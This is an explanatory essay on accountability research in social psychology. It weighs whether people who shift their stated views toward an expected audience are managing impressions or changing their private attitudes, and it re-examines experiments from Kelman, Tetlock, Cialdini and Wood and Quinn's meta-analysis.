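# Impression Management and Private Attitude Change in People Held Accountable

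## What accountability is and what counts as a private change of mind

In social psychology, accountability is the expectation that one may have to explain and justify one's views or decisions to someone else. Experimenters typically tell some people that they will have to defend an opinion, tell others that nobody will be able to trace their answers, and compare the two groups. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, a systematic review, covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. People who know the opinions of the person they must answer to often express views closer to that person's. They may have adjusted what they say to control how others see them, which psychologists call impression management. Or they may have changed their private attitude, the evaluation they hold when they expect no audience to learn of it.

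Suppose a student has to rate capital punishment on three seven-point scales, from unfair to fair, foolish to wise, and bad to good. The experimenter has said that another student, a consistent conservative who supports the death penalty, will see the ratings, and that the two will then discuss their opinions on tape. The student rates capital punishment somewhat more favorably than classmates who believe their answers are anonymous.

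Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, put 325 people through versions of this situation and had them rate four issues: capital punishment, affirmative action, university tuition and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Among participants who wrote down their thoughts before giving their ratings, those who expected no discussion averaged 4.80 on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more liberal. Those who expected a conservative partner averaged 4.37, and those who expected a liberal one averaged 5.49. These averages pool all four issues, so they do not show how far opinion on capital punishment alone moved. Among participants who gave their ratings first, the partner's politics made no reliable difference.

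The student may still think what he or she thought that morning and have shaded the answer to avoid an awkward conversation. Or the student may have tried to imagine how a conservative would argue, found some of it convincing and changed his or her mind. Tetlock and colleagues noted that people might also do some of both, moving their public position toward the audience and privately adopting some of its view. Asking the student would not settle the matter. Philip Tetlock, one of the experimenters, told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that some people move toward an audience deliberately while others do so without being aware of it.

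### The forms accountability takes

Organisational researchers often speak of "felt accountability" to stress that accountability is a matter of perception. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, describe a person as accountable when he or she expects an audience to evaluate his or her actions, thinks an explanation may be required, and believes that rewards or penalties depend on the evaluation. The evaluation need never take place, so an experimenter can create accountability with a paragraph of instructions and remove it by announcing that the planned discussion is cancelled. The instructions must be believable. Tetlock and colleagues had accountable participants sign their names, and afterwards asked everyone how they felt. On a seven-point scale of nervousness, the accountable participants averaged 4.30 and the others 3.11, which suggests that most of the accountable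 participants took the coming conversation seriously.

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, treat accountability as a bundle of variables: who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. Changing any of these may change what people say they think, or how they actually think.

If the student knows that the partner is conservative, the student can make a strategic attitude shift, which means moving one's stated view toward the audience's known view. If the partner's views are unknown, the student has no particular view to move toward, although a cautious person might still drift to the middle of the scale. Someone who learns of the audience only after taking a position is also less able to shift without looking weak. Tetlock and colleagues therefore predicted that people would conform to an audience whose views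 they knew, think self-critically when they did not know the audience's views, and justify themselves once they had committed to a position.

Audiences also differ in what they ask about. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, distinguish answering for how one made a decision (process accountability) from answering for its results (outcome accountability). *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Pitesa and Thau in which people made simulated investments on behalf of someone else. Participants who expected to explain the outcome made more of the risky choices that were likely to profit themselves and cost the other party money, while those who expected to explain their decision process made fewer. An opinion on capital punishment has no outcome to check, so experiments on attitudes, in which the student has to give reasons, are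 closer to process accountability.

Patil and colleagues point out that in laboratory comparisons of process and outcome accountability, participants in the process groups seldom knew what their evaluators regarded as a good procedure, whereas those in the outcome groups often knew the standard in advance. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from whether participants knew their audience's standards. Patil and colleagues also suspect that small differences in wording matter, such as whether people are asked to explain a conclusion or told that they will be required to. Two experiments on "accountability" may thus have put their participants under rather different pressures.

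### Going along and being persuaded

The distinction between public agreement and private acceptance predates most of this research. Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Normative influence is influence to conform to others' expectations, while informational influence is influence to accept what others tell us as evidence about reality. Either can occur without the other. A person may repeat a group's opinion without believing it, or learn something from an opponent they have no wish to please.

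Textbooks usually pair each reason with a result. OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming*, for example, treats private acceptance as the normal result of informational influence. The student's case shows why this pairing is only approximate. The conservative partner has not yet offered any arguments when the student fills in the scales, so any persuasion so far is self-persuasion, and it may have begun with the purely normative wish to get through the conversation without embarrassment.

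The psychologist Herbert Kelman found early evidence that how much people agree in public can differ from how much they change their minds in private. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Kelman (2006) recalls an experiment published in 1953 in which seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that contradicted their opinions and then wrote essays on the subject. Some pupils were strongly encouraged to support the speaker, including with an assured reward, while others had much more freedom. The pupils under pressure conformed most in their essays, but the freer pupils changed their attitudes most on a separate questionnaire. The two groups therefore ranked differently on the two measures, which would not be expected if private change were just a weaker form of public change.

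Kelman came to think that two categories were too few, and proposed three processes:

- Compliance is accepting influence in order to win a reward or approval from someone, or to avoid punishment or disapproval.
- Identification is accepting influence in order to keep up a satisfying relationship with a person or group that forms part of how one sees oneself.
- Internalization is accepting influence because the new position fits one's own values.

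The processes should differ in when a student expresses the new opinion. A student who complies will express the conservative opinion only when the conservative partner can find out. A student who identifies with the partner may express it in private and believe it, but only while thinking about the relationship. A student who has internalized the opinion should express it whenever the relevant values come up, regardless of who is listening.

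Kelman tested the predictions in an experiment published in 1958. Black college freshmen listened to one of four recorded interviews about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 decision on school segregation. The speaker seemed powerful (able to reward and punish), attractive, credible, or none of these. The students then filled in three questionnaires. The speaker would be able to see the first but not the other two, and the second, unlike the third, reminded students of the speaker. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change in attitude only when the speaker could see their answers. Those who had heard the attractive speaker showed it only when they were reminded of the speaker, and those who had heard the credible speaker showed it whether or not they were reminded of the speaker or the speaker could see their answers.

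A confidential questionnaire handed out minutes after the event can detect compliance, but if it also reminds people of the audience, identification will look like lasting conviction. Kelman argued that the difference matters in practice because nobody can predict what people will later do without knowing how deep a change goes.

### A stated view as belief plus adjustment

A simple model helps to keep the quantities apart:

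stated view = belief + adjustment for the audience

When no audience is expected, the adjustment should be close to zero and the stated view should match the belief. An audience can then alter the stated view through either term. To find out how much each contributed, an experimenter can remove the audience and ask again. Any return toward the starting point is snap-back; Tetlock, in the interview with Beck, called such movements "elastic-band shifts". Whatever part of the shift remains, divided by the original shift, is the retained share:

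retained share = (view after the audience is gone − starting view) ÷ (view stated to the audience − starting view)

In an invented example on the same liberal-to-conservative scale, a student would privately answer 4.8, tells the conservative audience 3.8, and answers 4.5 after the experimenter cancels the discussion. The student first shifts 1.0 points toward the conservative side, and 0.3 points of that shift remain after the cancellation. The retained share is therefore 30 per cent, and the other 70 per cent of the shift disappears.

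It is tempting to conclude that 30 per cent of the shift was belief and 70 per cent was show. That follows only if the adjustment really falls to zero when the audience goes, and if the belief stays put between the two answers. Neither is certain. Quite different histories produce the same three answers:

| What happened to the student | Belief, with audience | Adjustment, with audience | Belief, afterwards | Adjustment, afterwards |
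|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief a little and exaggerated the change | 4.5 | −0.7 | 4.5 | 0 |
| Never changed belief, but did not want to look inconsistent to the experimenter | 4.8 | −1.0 | 4.8 | −0.3 |
| Changed belief fully, then mostly changed back once the conservative arguments no longer mattered | 3.8 | 0 | 4.5 | 0 |

In every row the student says 3.8 and later 4.5. The retained share is too large as a measure of changed belief if the student still wants to impress the experimenter, and too small if a real change fades quickly.

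A group's average retained share can hide differences between people. An average of 0.3 could mean that everyone kept 30% of the shift, or that three people in ten kept all of it and the rest kept none. The retained share also becomes unstable when the original shift is small. In the 1989 experiment, the shift toward the conservative audience was only 0.43 points, so an error of 0.1 in a later private average would move the retained share by about 0.23.

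Results in scale points are also hard to compare across experiments, since one researcher may use seven-point ratings and another a hundred-point line. Researchers usually solve this with the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups (a measure of how spread out the scores are). If two groups' averages differ by 1.0 points and the standard deviation within each group is 1.25, d is 0.8. By convention, psychologists call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

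A rough calculation from the test statistics that Tetlock and colleagues published, assuming groups of equal size, gives a d of about 0.6 for the shift toward the conservative partner and nearly 0.8 for the shift toward the liberal partner. If scores were normally distributed, a d of 0.6 would mean that about 73 per cent of the people expecting a conservative scored as more conservative than the average for people expecting no one. That is a sizeable effect for a few sentences of instructions, though the groups still overlap a great deal.

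Mixing scale points and d can be misleading because they can give different values for the share of a public shift that remains in private. Suppose the public shift is 1.0 points with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the private remainder is 0.3 points with a standard deviation of 1.5, because people's answers vary more when they are alone. The retained share is 0.3 in scale points, but the values of d are 1.0 and 0.2, which give a share of 0.2.

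### Getting at the private attitude

Experimenters have tried several ways of taking the adjustment out of the answer:

- They cancel the expected discussion and ask for the opinion again.
- They collect people's thoughts in confidence, before or after the public answer.
- They persuade people that a machine can read their true attitudes, so that lying seems pointless (the bogus pipeline).
- They record signs of bodily arousal, which may show whether people feel uneasy about what they have said.
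- They repeat the question in private, sometimes after a delay of days or weeks.

All of these methods record a response that a person gives in some situation, and inferring the person's belief from it requires an assumption about that situation. Even the unaccountable participants in the 1989 experiment, who used a code number instead of a name, knew that researchers at another institution would read what they wrote.

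The problem also arose in a much simpler task used by Deutsch and Gerard, who asked college students to match the length of lines after hearing other people unanimously give wrong answers. Students who sat face to face with the others made an average of 7.08 errors in the direction of the group, while those who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing buttons made 5.92. The second figure may overstate private acceptance by including some ordinary compliance, because questionnaires afterwards showed that many of the students behind the partitions had not realised that the others could not tell who was answering.

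Anonymity also does not remove every wish to go along with a group. In another version of the experiment, students sat behind the same partitions, but the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest errors. Errors rose to an average of 12.47, and seven of the fifteen students in that condition mentioned, without prompting, feeling obligated to the other members.

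## The two explanations and whether experiments can separate them

Some social psychologists attribute a changed answer to impression management, the wish to impress others. Others prefer an intrapsychic explanation, which attributes the change to processes inside the person, such as the wish to be consistent. Comparing public answers with private ones helps decide between these explanations only if they predict different results, and social psychologists have disagreed since the 1970s about whether they do.

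The dispute grew out of induced-compliance experiments, in which a researcher leads people to argue against their own view and then measures their attitude. People often end up closer to the position they argued for, and in many of these experiments a small payment for arguing shifts them more than a large one.

### Looking consistent

Tedeschi, Schlenker and Bonoma, in *Cognitive Dissonance: Private Ratiocination or Public Spectacle?* (1971), interpreted much of this attitude change as an effort to look consistent. Others distrust people who contradict themselves, so people have reason to keep their statements consistent whether or not inconsistency bothers them privately. Suppose a participant finishes a dull task, accepts a dollar to tell the next student that it was interesting, and then has to rate it for the experimenter. Calling it dull would be admitting that they misled someone for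 a dollar. A mildly favourable rating avoids that embarrassment, even if the participant doesn't believe it.

Schlenker, Leary and colleagues (1980) developed this idea in more detail in *Self-Presentational Analysis of the Effects of Incentives on Attitude Change*. People who have done something discreditable can offer an excuse, which denies responsibility, or a justification, which accepts responsibility but plays down the harm. Experimenters usually stress that participants are free to refuse, so an excuse will not convince the experimenters. But participants can justify giving the speech by claiming not to disagree with it much, because it would then have misled nobody. A large payment gives them an excuse ("I did it for the money"), so well-paid participants have less need to adjust their answers.

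The same reasoning predicts when the effect of payment should reverse. A large payment can look like a bribe, which makes taking it embarrassing. Milton Rosenberg suggested in 1965 that people who feared looking bribed would refuse to change their attitudes. Schlenker and his co-authors expected the opposite, because experimenters seldom know what a participant thought beforehand. Someone who accepts $10 to write an essay and then declares fierce opposition to it has plainly written it for the money, while someone who reports a moderate view seems to have held that view all along. Attitude change should therefore increase with payment when the situation brings bribery to mind, and decrease otherwise. Their three experiments supported both predictions. They also cited an earlier experiment by Gerard, Conolley and Wilhelmy, in which attitudes changed less when the payment was adequate than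 when it was too small or too large.

### Being consistent

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957, explains the effect of small payments without reference to an audience. Two conflicting thoughts cause discomfort, which motivates people to change one of them. "The task was dull" conflicts with "I told someone it was interesting". Participants cannot take back the statement, so according to the theory they change their opinion of the task, and their later rating is sincere. A large payment gives them a good reason for having made the statement, so they have less discomfort to remove.

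Beasley and Joslyn looked for the same process outside the laboratory in *Cognitive dissonance and post-decision attitude change in six presidential elections*, comparing Americans' ratings of the two main candidates before and immediately after elections between 1972 and 1996. The changes in the ratings supported the idea that people reduce dissonance after committing to a candidate by voting. Because the ballot is secret, few voters can have been trying to look consistent with a vote that others had seen them cast. But they gave their ratings to survey researchers and often told them how they had voted.

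Textbooks such as BCcampus' *Changing Attitudes by Changing Behavior* present dissonance alongside Daryl Bem's self-perception theory. Bem, a psychologist, proposed that people partly learn their own attitudes as an observer would, by looking at what they do and under what circumstances. A participant who praised the task for one dollar may conclude that he or she rather liked it, while one who praised it for twenty can attribute the praise to the money. Self-perception theory predicts the same result as dissonance theory, but without assuming discomfort or a wish to be consistent. It works best when people's existing opinions are weak or vague.

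Self-perception offers an intrapsychic explanation of what looks like simple conformity in a student who expects to meet a conservative. Tetlock and colleagues suggested that people preparing for the discussion might try to imagine how their partner thinks. Conservative arguments would then come to mind more easily, and people might take this as a sign of where they stand. If so, the shift should be larger when people have time to write down their thoughts before rating the issues. Under the rival explanation, people adopt the acceptable position with hardly any thought, so the order should make no difference. But a larger shift after writing would not by itself show that the change was sincere, because people who have spent five minutes thinking about the coming conversation may also have a better idea of what they would prefer not to say in it.

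### How each side can absorb the other's findings

Tetlock and Manstead (1985), in *Impression management versus intrapsychic explanations in social psychology*, argued that the dispute resists decisive experiments because each side can take in the other's findings by adding assumptions. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An experimenter compares answers that an audience will see with answers that it will not. On the simplest reading, impression management predicts a changed attitude only in the public answers, and intrapsychic theories predict it in both.
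2. Suppose the change also appears in private. A defender of impression management can reply that the setting was not truly private, that people were imagining an audience, or that they have presented themselves in this way so often that they do it when alone.
3. Suppose instead that the change appears only in public. A dissonance theorist can reply that a public statement is harder to take back and so arouses more dissonance. A self-perception theorist can reply that people treat their public statements as better evidence of what they think.
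4. Both theories survive either result, and the same replies are available after the next experiment.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter which explanation is correct. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, give the example of leaders whose speeches become simpler as a crisis approaches war. The change can serve as a warning whether the leaders have stopped seeing the other side's point of view or are only pretending not to see it. But a negotiator deciding whether to offer a compromise would want to know which is true.

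Their chapter concerns integrative complexity, a score from 1 to 7 for how many sides of an issue a text distinguishes and how far it connects them. A text that condemns capital punishment as barbaric and allows no other view scores 1. One that considers both the worst crimes and the risk of executing an innocent person, without connecting the two, scores 3. Most researchers who use the measure assume that people who write simply are thinking simply. An impression-management theorist would say that people choose a simple style to look firm or a complex one to look reasonable.

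Tetlock and Manstead reviewed two ways of telling the two explanations apart. Researchers can compare public documents with private ones from the same period. If the stress of a crisis makes leaders think more simply, the change should appear in both, but if leaders are only posing, it should appear only in the public documents. Suedfeld and colleagues count two studies that found this difference and three that did not.

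Researchers can also look for simplification where people have little reason to manage impressions. University students wrote less complex texts when an experimenter exposed them to noise, and other students' complexity fell as an important examination approached. The writings of novelists and scientists also became less complex during periods of acute social stress, even though these writers had no part in resolving the crisis. These findings make it hard to explain every drop in complexity as a message to an opponent, but they do not show that any particular leader's speech was sincere.

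Cases in which leaders acted against their apparent interest don't separate the two explanations either. A government planning a surprise attack would benefit from sounding open to compromise, yet its statements typically become less complex before the attack. Saddam Hussein's statements also became simpler as a United Nations deadline approached. But impression management could still explain these cases if the leaders meant to look immovable and hoped that their opponents would give way. Suedfeld and colleagues say that nobody can settle the point without seeing into the leader's mind.

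### What the added assumptions cost

Theorists often have good reason to add assumptions to a theory, but the enlarged theory should still rule out some possible results. The assumptions added to the two explanations differ a good deal in this respect.

Treating the experimenter as an audience does little to weaken the impression-management theory. It implies that attitudes should change less when people give their ratings to someone who does not know what they did earlier, which an experiment can test. Schlenker and his co-authors found that attitudes did change more when participants thought the people receiving their answers had observed their behaviour. A dissonance theorist can reply that being watched makes the act more uncomfortable. That reply is weaker if everyone has acted in the same way and only the recipient of the ratings differs, because the dissonance should already exist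 before anyone gives a rating.

The assumption about bribery even strengthened the theory, because researchers could use it to describe in advance the situations in which the effect of payment should reverse.

Defenders of the impression management explanation concede more when they appeal to habit. Leary and Kowalski (1990), in *Impression Management*, describe employees who tuck in their shirts and smile on entering the boss's office without noticing. A habit like that could well operate when no one is looking. But habits form around the audiences people usually meet, so a student alone in a room should drift toward opinions that are respectable in general. Habit gives no reason to expect a drift toward the opinions of one conservative whom the student no longer expects to meet. The explanation can therefore still be tested, provided its defenders say which habits people have before they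 see the results. However, if a person automatically produces the acceptable opinion, even in private, and has no other opinion, calling it a pose no longer tells us much about what the person believes.

Impression management theory can be extended to private settings by assuming that people imagine an audience. One can reasonably suspect that a president writes private letters with historians in mind, or that officials in a confidential meeting want to impress their colleagues. Suedfeld and colleagues extend this reasoning to the point where people are also trying to impress themselves and thought itself is a performance. The theory is then, in their words, "completely immune from disconfirmation", because there is no setting in which it predicts that the effect will disappear.

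Festinger's original dissonance theory covered any two thoughts that clashed, including those of a person who stands in the rain and does not get wet. In *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance*, Greenwald and Ronis (1978) observed that later versions of the theory no longer covered some of the original examples and data. In these versions, people seemed to be protecting their self-esteem more than their logical consistency, and Greenwald and Ronis suggested that the revised theory might be a different one that predated Festinger's.

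The revised theory still makes predictions, but many are now the same as its rival's. Numerous experiments had found that people who argue against their own attitudes change them only when they seem responsible for some bad consequence. People would want to justify such an act whether they were protecting their self-esteem or their reputation.

### Presidents before and after the election

One set of data from Tetlock's earlier work has long been open to both explanations. In *Pre- to post-election shifts in presidential rhetoric* (1981), he scored the complexity of statements by American presidents from McKinley to Ford. The psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum reports in Scientific American's *Your Favorite Candidate Speaks Simplistically. That's OK. For Now* that every president except Herbert Hoover spoke more complexly in office than as a candidate.

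Impression management offers a simple explanation of the pattern. Voters like confidence, so candidates sound certain. A president has to defend decisions that disappoint some voters, and can soften their criticism by showing that he has considered the other side.

The intrapsychic reading is just as natural. A new president gains access to information and advisers that a candidate lacks, and may realize that the problems are more complicated than he had thought. Suedfeld and colleagues also suggest that a long campaign exhausts people, and that exhausted people think in simpler terms. Robert E. Lee's letters and orders became less complex as the Civil War turned against him, and regained their complexity as soon as he had decided to surrender.

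When presidents ran for re-election, their speeches became simple again. Tannenbaum rightly takes this as evidence against the learning explanation, since a president does not forget in an election year what he learned in the previous three years. It is not evidence against the exhaustion explanation, because the second campaign is tiring too.

Either account can be made to fit Hoover after the fact. If the others were managing impressions, his goals may not have changed when he was elected. If they were learning, he may have had less to learn after seven years in the cabinet. The explanation from experience can at least be checked against William Howard Taft, who also came to the presidency from the cabinet. His rhetoric did shift, which counts against that explanation.

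Later research on Danish politicians suggests a third explanation, which is that the job itself changes how they speak. Frederik Hjorth, a political scientist, found that Danish politicians speak less simply when they become ministers. According to the University of Copenhagen (2025), he attributes the change to the demands of the role rather than to personal style or learning. Ministers have to handle technical and legal detail, present bills in formal language, and talk more about regulation and less about taxes or immigration. The Danish result does not apply directly to Tetlock's scores, because using jargon and legal detail is different from seeing several sides of a question. But a president may also sound more complex because he is talking about different topics.

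*Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate*, a study of 381,609 political speeches, controlled for whether a speaker's party was in government, because holding office can affect the complexity of speeches. An approaching election does not always have the effect that Tetlock found. In Canada, complexity rose among the governing party's members of parliament before an election was called and fell among the opposition's, though campaign speeches were much simpler than speeches in parliament.

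Better comparisons could separate some of these explanations. Letters that candidates wrote to friends during the campaign should be simple if exhaustion or ignorance was the cause, and more complex than the speeches if the candidates were posing. Letters would also help because other people write many presidential speeches. Another comparison is with defeated candidates, who go through the same exhausting campaign but never take office. Their complexity should recover if exhaustion was the cause and stay where it was if winners learn on the job. In 2003 Suedfeld and colleagues knew of no study that had followed people as they lost power and moved into opposition. The impression management prediction for the losers depends on what they want next, so defenders of that explanation would have to state their prediction beforehand.

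### Allowing for both motives

Barry Schlenker, one of the originators of the impression-management account, later proposed a broader idea, self-identification, in which people present themselves as a certain kind of person for their own benefit as well as for others. A student who calls the death penalty fair may want the conservative partner to think him or her tough-minded, and may also enjoy feeling tough-minded. This view can explain why some attitude change remains in private, because people maintain a self-image even when they are alone.

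Leary and Kowalski were willing to use the broader term, self-identification, but objected to calling its private part "self-presentation to the self". People often maintain a private self-image entirely in thought, and if that counts as presentation, so could any thought about oneself. Public self-presentation also lets people deceive an audience, hide their purposes from it and get things from it that they could not get otherwise, which is usually not possible in private. Leary and Kowalski point out that Schlenker's idea does not require the public and private processes to be the same. Self-identification is therefore most useful as a name for a family of motives that researchers still have to measure separately.

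One way to separate the two explanations is to make the motives conflict. Gollwitzer and Wicklund (1985), in *Self-Symbolizing and the Neglect of Others' Perspectives*, recruited people who were committed to a particular identity, such as being a professional woman, and arranged social cues that encouraged them to describe themselves in ways that conflicted with it. They predicted that people who needed to affirm the identity would respond less to what another person wanted. This design has an advantage over simply comparing public and private answers, because someone who displeases an audience to keep up a self-image can hardly be doing it to please that audience.

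In *Distinguishing Intrapsychic From Interpersonal Motives in Psychological Theory and Research* (2015), Leary and colleagues argued that psychologists had mixed up the two kinds of motive in research on cognitive dissonance, self-esteem, biased judgment, the accounts people give after doing wrong, and several other subjects. They called on researchers to consider how much each kind contributes and to design studies that separate them.

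In the student's case, this would mean independently varying whether the student thinks through a conservative's arguments and whether a conservative will see the ratings, which gives four groups. If thinking alone moved opinion by 0.3 points, being seen alone moved it by 0.1, and the two together moved it by 0.4, the effects would add up, and most of the shift would come from thinking. If the two together moved opinion by 0.9 points, each would be strengthening the other, and it would make no sense to ask how much of the shift came from each. The 1989 experiment by Tetlock and colleagues cannot distinguish these cases because it had no group that studied a conservative's arguments without expecting to meet a conservative.

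Tetlock and colleagues applied similar reasoning to people who had already taken a position. Some participants wrote down their confidential thoughts only after giving their ratings. The researchers expected those thoughts to become simpler and more one-sided even among people who were not accountable, because dissonance alone would push them to justify themselves. Among accountable people, concern about the coming discussion would add to that pressure. The difference between the groups would then estimate what the audience contributed, assuming that an audience does not itself increase dissonance.

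### What each position predicts

The predictions below concern a person who has moved their stated view toward the known view of an audience. They assume that the person believes the cancellation is real, the thoughts are confidential and the machine works. Dissonance theory applies only if the person felt free to choose what to say. A theory that allows for both motives is consistent with the person keeping any share of the shift, from none to all, so it is testable only if it predicts who will keep more or under what conditions.

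| Position | Audience cancelled | Confidential thoughts | Bogus pipeline | Private re-test after a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impression management for a real audience | Full snap-back, unless the person wants to look consistent to the experimenter | No different from the thoughts of people who expect no audience | The person reports the original view | The original view |
| Impression management that includes imagined audiences and oneself | Any result | Any result | Any result | Any result |
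| Cognitive dissonance | Little snap-back | One-sided support for the stated view, even without an audience | The shift remains | The shift remains, since changing back would revive the inconsistency |
| Self-perception | Little snap-back if the person takes the statement as his or her own opinion, more if he or she puts it down to the audience | Thoughts lean toward the new view | The shift remains as far as the person has inferred a new opinion | The shift remains unless later behaviour suggests a different opinion |
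| Self-identification | Partial snap-back, and less of it when the new view suits the person's self-image | Thoughts lean toward the new view when it suits the person's self-image | The part meant for others disappears | The part that suits the person's self-image remains |

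## Experiments that cancel the expected audience

In these experiments, the experimenter usually tells participants that they will soon discuss an issue with someone who disagrees with them, or hear a speech against their own view. Participants rate the issue while they wait. The experimenter then cancels the discussion or speech and asks them to rate the issue again. A control group rates the same issue without expecting a discussion or speech.

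Some experimenters have the same people rate the issue twice, once while they are waiting for the audience and again after they hear it has been cancelled. Others have one group rate the issue while waiting and a separate group rate it after hearing about the cancellation. People who rate the issue only once have no earlier answer to stay consistent with, but the experimenter cannot see whether any particular person changed back.

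In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) combined the results of experiments that warned people that someone was about to argue against their view. They expressed each result as an effect size d, which is positive if the warned people were closer to the opposing view than the control group and negative if they were further from it. By their count, seven of the experiments included a cancellation.

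### The cancellation experiments

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues (1973) told students in writing that they would encounter the arguments of a fellow student who disagreed with them. Some expected to discuss their opinions with this partner, and others expected to record them privately. Across both groups, the warned students were slightly closer to the partner's view than the control group was (d = 0.19). After the researchers cancelled the encounter, they were slightly further away (d = −0.15). Cialdini proposed that people move toward the middle of the scale when they expect an opponent, because a moderate position makes them look flexible and is easy to defend. In his account, they no longer need that position once the opponent is gone.

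In 1976 Cialdini and another group of colleagues found that the direction of the shift seemed to depend on how much people cared about the issue. In their first experiment, female high school students considered questions such as whether to wait a year after leaving school before marrying. Those who thought the issue unimportant moved toward the opponent (d = 0.29), while those who thought it important moved away (d = −0.31). These shifts almost cancel out, for an overall d of −0.02. A second experiment, about a university policy that would start either at once or in several years, gave a similar pattern, with 0.35 for the distant policy and −0.23 for the immediate one. The groups had only 15 to 20 members each, and none of the four shifts is statistically reliable on its own.

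Hass and Mann (1976) used a more intimidating opponent. Their participants heard in person that an expert was about to deliver a highly persuasive message on a factual question. In the first experiment, the views of people waiting for the message differed from the control group's by 1.01, a large effect, and the views of those told it was cancelled differed by 0.49. In the second experiment, the differences were 1.16 and 0.57. Hass and Mann also told some people about the message without leading them to expect to hear it. These people did not change their views significantly, even when told that the speaker was an expert and the message highly persuasive.

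McFarland, Ross and Conway (1984) also warned people of a persuasive message from an expert on a factual question, but did so in writing. In their third experiment, the 20 people who still expected the message had shifted by 0.53, while the 18 who had heard it was cancelled had shifted by 0.11.

In an experiment by Petty (1977), by contrast, the topic affected the participants directly, and they moved away from the opposing view when they expected to encounter it (−0.27). After the cancellation, they remained further from that view than the control group (−0.36).

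### How much of the shift remained

The table gives the retained share for each experiment, using the effect sizes that Wood and Quinn calculated. The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show roughly how large or small the true effect could be, given the number of people tested.

| Experiment | Opponent | d while expected | d after cancellation | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
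| Cialdini and colleagues (1973) | Fellow student | 0.19 (−0.29 to 0.66) | −0.15 (−0.60 to 0.30) | None |
| Cialdini and colleagues (1976), first experiment | Peer | −0.02 (−0.46 to 0.42) | −0.15 (−0.59 to 0.30) | No overall shift to retain |
| Hass and Mann (1976), first experiment | Expert | 1.01 (0.22 to 1.80) | 0.49 (−0.16 to 1.14) | 49% |
| Hass and Mann (1976), second experiment | Expert | 1.16 (0.62 to 1.71) | 0.57 (−0.02 to 1.17) | 49% |
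| McFarland and colleagues (1984), third experiment | Expert | 0.53 (−0.01 to 1.08) | 0.11 (−0.45 to 0.67) | 21% |
| Petty (1977) | Peer | −0.27 (−0.73 to 0.18) | −0.36 (−0.82 to 0.09) | Moved away and stayed away |

The percentages are much less certain than they look. The least uncertain of the three comes from Hass and Mann's second experiment, where the shift after cancellation could plausibly have been anywhere from about zero to 1.17. Even if the original shift was exactly 1.16, the retained share could have been anything from none to all of it.

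Wood and Quinn also averaged the results, giving more weight to the more precise experiments. In 20 studies, people expecting an appeal had shifted toward it by an average of 0.37 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.46). In the seven studies that cancelled the appeal, the average shift afterwards was 0.08 (−0.09 to 0.25). Wood and Quinn concluded that the shifts lasted only as long as people expected the appeal. Dividing 0.08 by 0.37 suggests that people kept about 22 per cent of the shift.

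But most of the 20 studies had no cancellation, so the two averages come largely from different experiments. The average of 0.08 also depends heavily on one study, by William McGuire and Susan Millman (1965), which had 96 people in each group and so carries about a third of the weight. Wood and Quinn list its effect of 0.24 among the cancelled messages, but elsewhere they describe the same figure as a shift before people received the message. If the participants were still expecting the message, the study doesn't belong in the average of 0.08.

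How much of the change lasts after the cancellation depends heavily on which studies are averaged, according to a rough recalculation from the published confidence intervals. For the six experiments in the table, which all have figures from before and after the cancellation, the average change falls from about 0.30 to almost exactly zero. For the three with an expert opponent, it falls from about 0.88 to 0.37, so 42 per cent remains. The confidence interval for the 0.37 runs from about 0.03 to 0.72, so some of the change probably outlasted the cancellation.

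The experiments with peers lower the overall average, but they are weak evidence about whether people keep a shift, because on average people hardly shifted toward the peer in the first place. The shift may look small partly because of how Wood and Quinn calculated it. Cialdini's group had reported changes measured from the control group's average, and to be cautious Wood and Quinn multiplied the standard deviations by the square root of two. Without that adjustment, the 1973 shift would have been about 0.27 instead of 0.19.

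### Shifts in private

In 16 studies in which people expected to give their opinions privately on a questionnaire, Wood and Quinn found an average shift of 0.40 toward the opponent. In the two studies in which people expected to discuss or defend their opinions, the average was −0.14, slightly away from the opponent. If people shifted to impress someone, the pattern should have been the reverse, with the largest shifts when that person would hear what they thought.

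The two groups of studies differed in more than privacy, so this evidence against impression management is weaker than it looks. The figure of −0.14 matches the combined result of Cialdini's 1976 experiment and Petty's. In both, the opponent was a peer and many participants cared about the topic. Most of the private studies used expert opponents. The contrast could therefore come from the type of opponent or how much participants cared about the topic, rather than from privacy.

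A fairer test varies privacy within the same experiment. Deaux (1968) and Cialdini's 1973 experiment both did this, so Wood and Quinn left them out of the comparison between studies. In these two experiments, people who expected an immediate discussion of an unimportant topic shifted by 0.87, and those who expected to answer privately shifted by 0.29. If privacy had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time. This doesn't meet the usual 5 per cent standard, but the difference is in the direction that impression management predicts. Wood and Quinn accepted that expecting a discussion can make people adjust their views to create a good impression, at least when the topic doesn't matter much to them.

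The 16 private studies still need an explanation, because participants who expected only to fill in a questionnaire had no discussion partner to please. They may have wanted to please the experimenter, who would read the questionnaire, but it is less obvious why this would move them toward the speaker's opinion unless they thought the experimenter shared it.

If people move to the middle to look open-minded, as Cialdini's theory holds, they should also do so when they don't know which side the opponent is on. Yet in three studies in which people knew the topic but not the opponent's position, the average shift toward the middle was only 0.11. Wood and Quinn took this as a sign that people were agreeing with the particular view they expected to hear. This evidence is weak, because one of the studies had ten people in each group and another had twelve, and the confidence interval runs from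 −0.25 to 0.46, so a shift as large as the general average of 0.37 remains possible.

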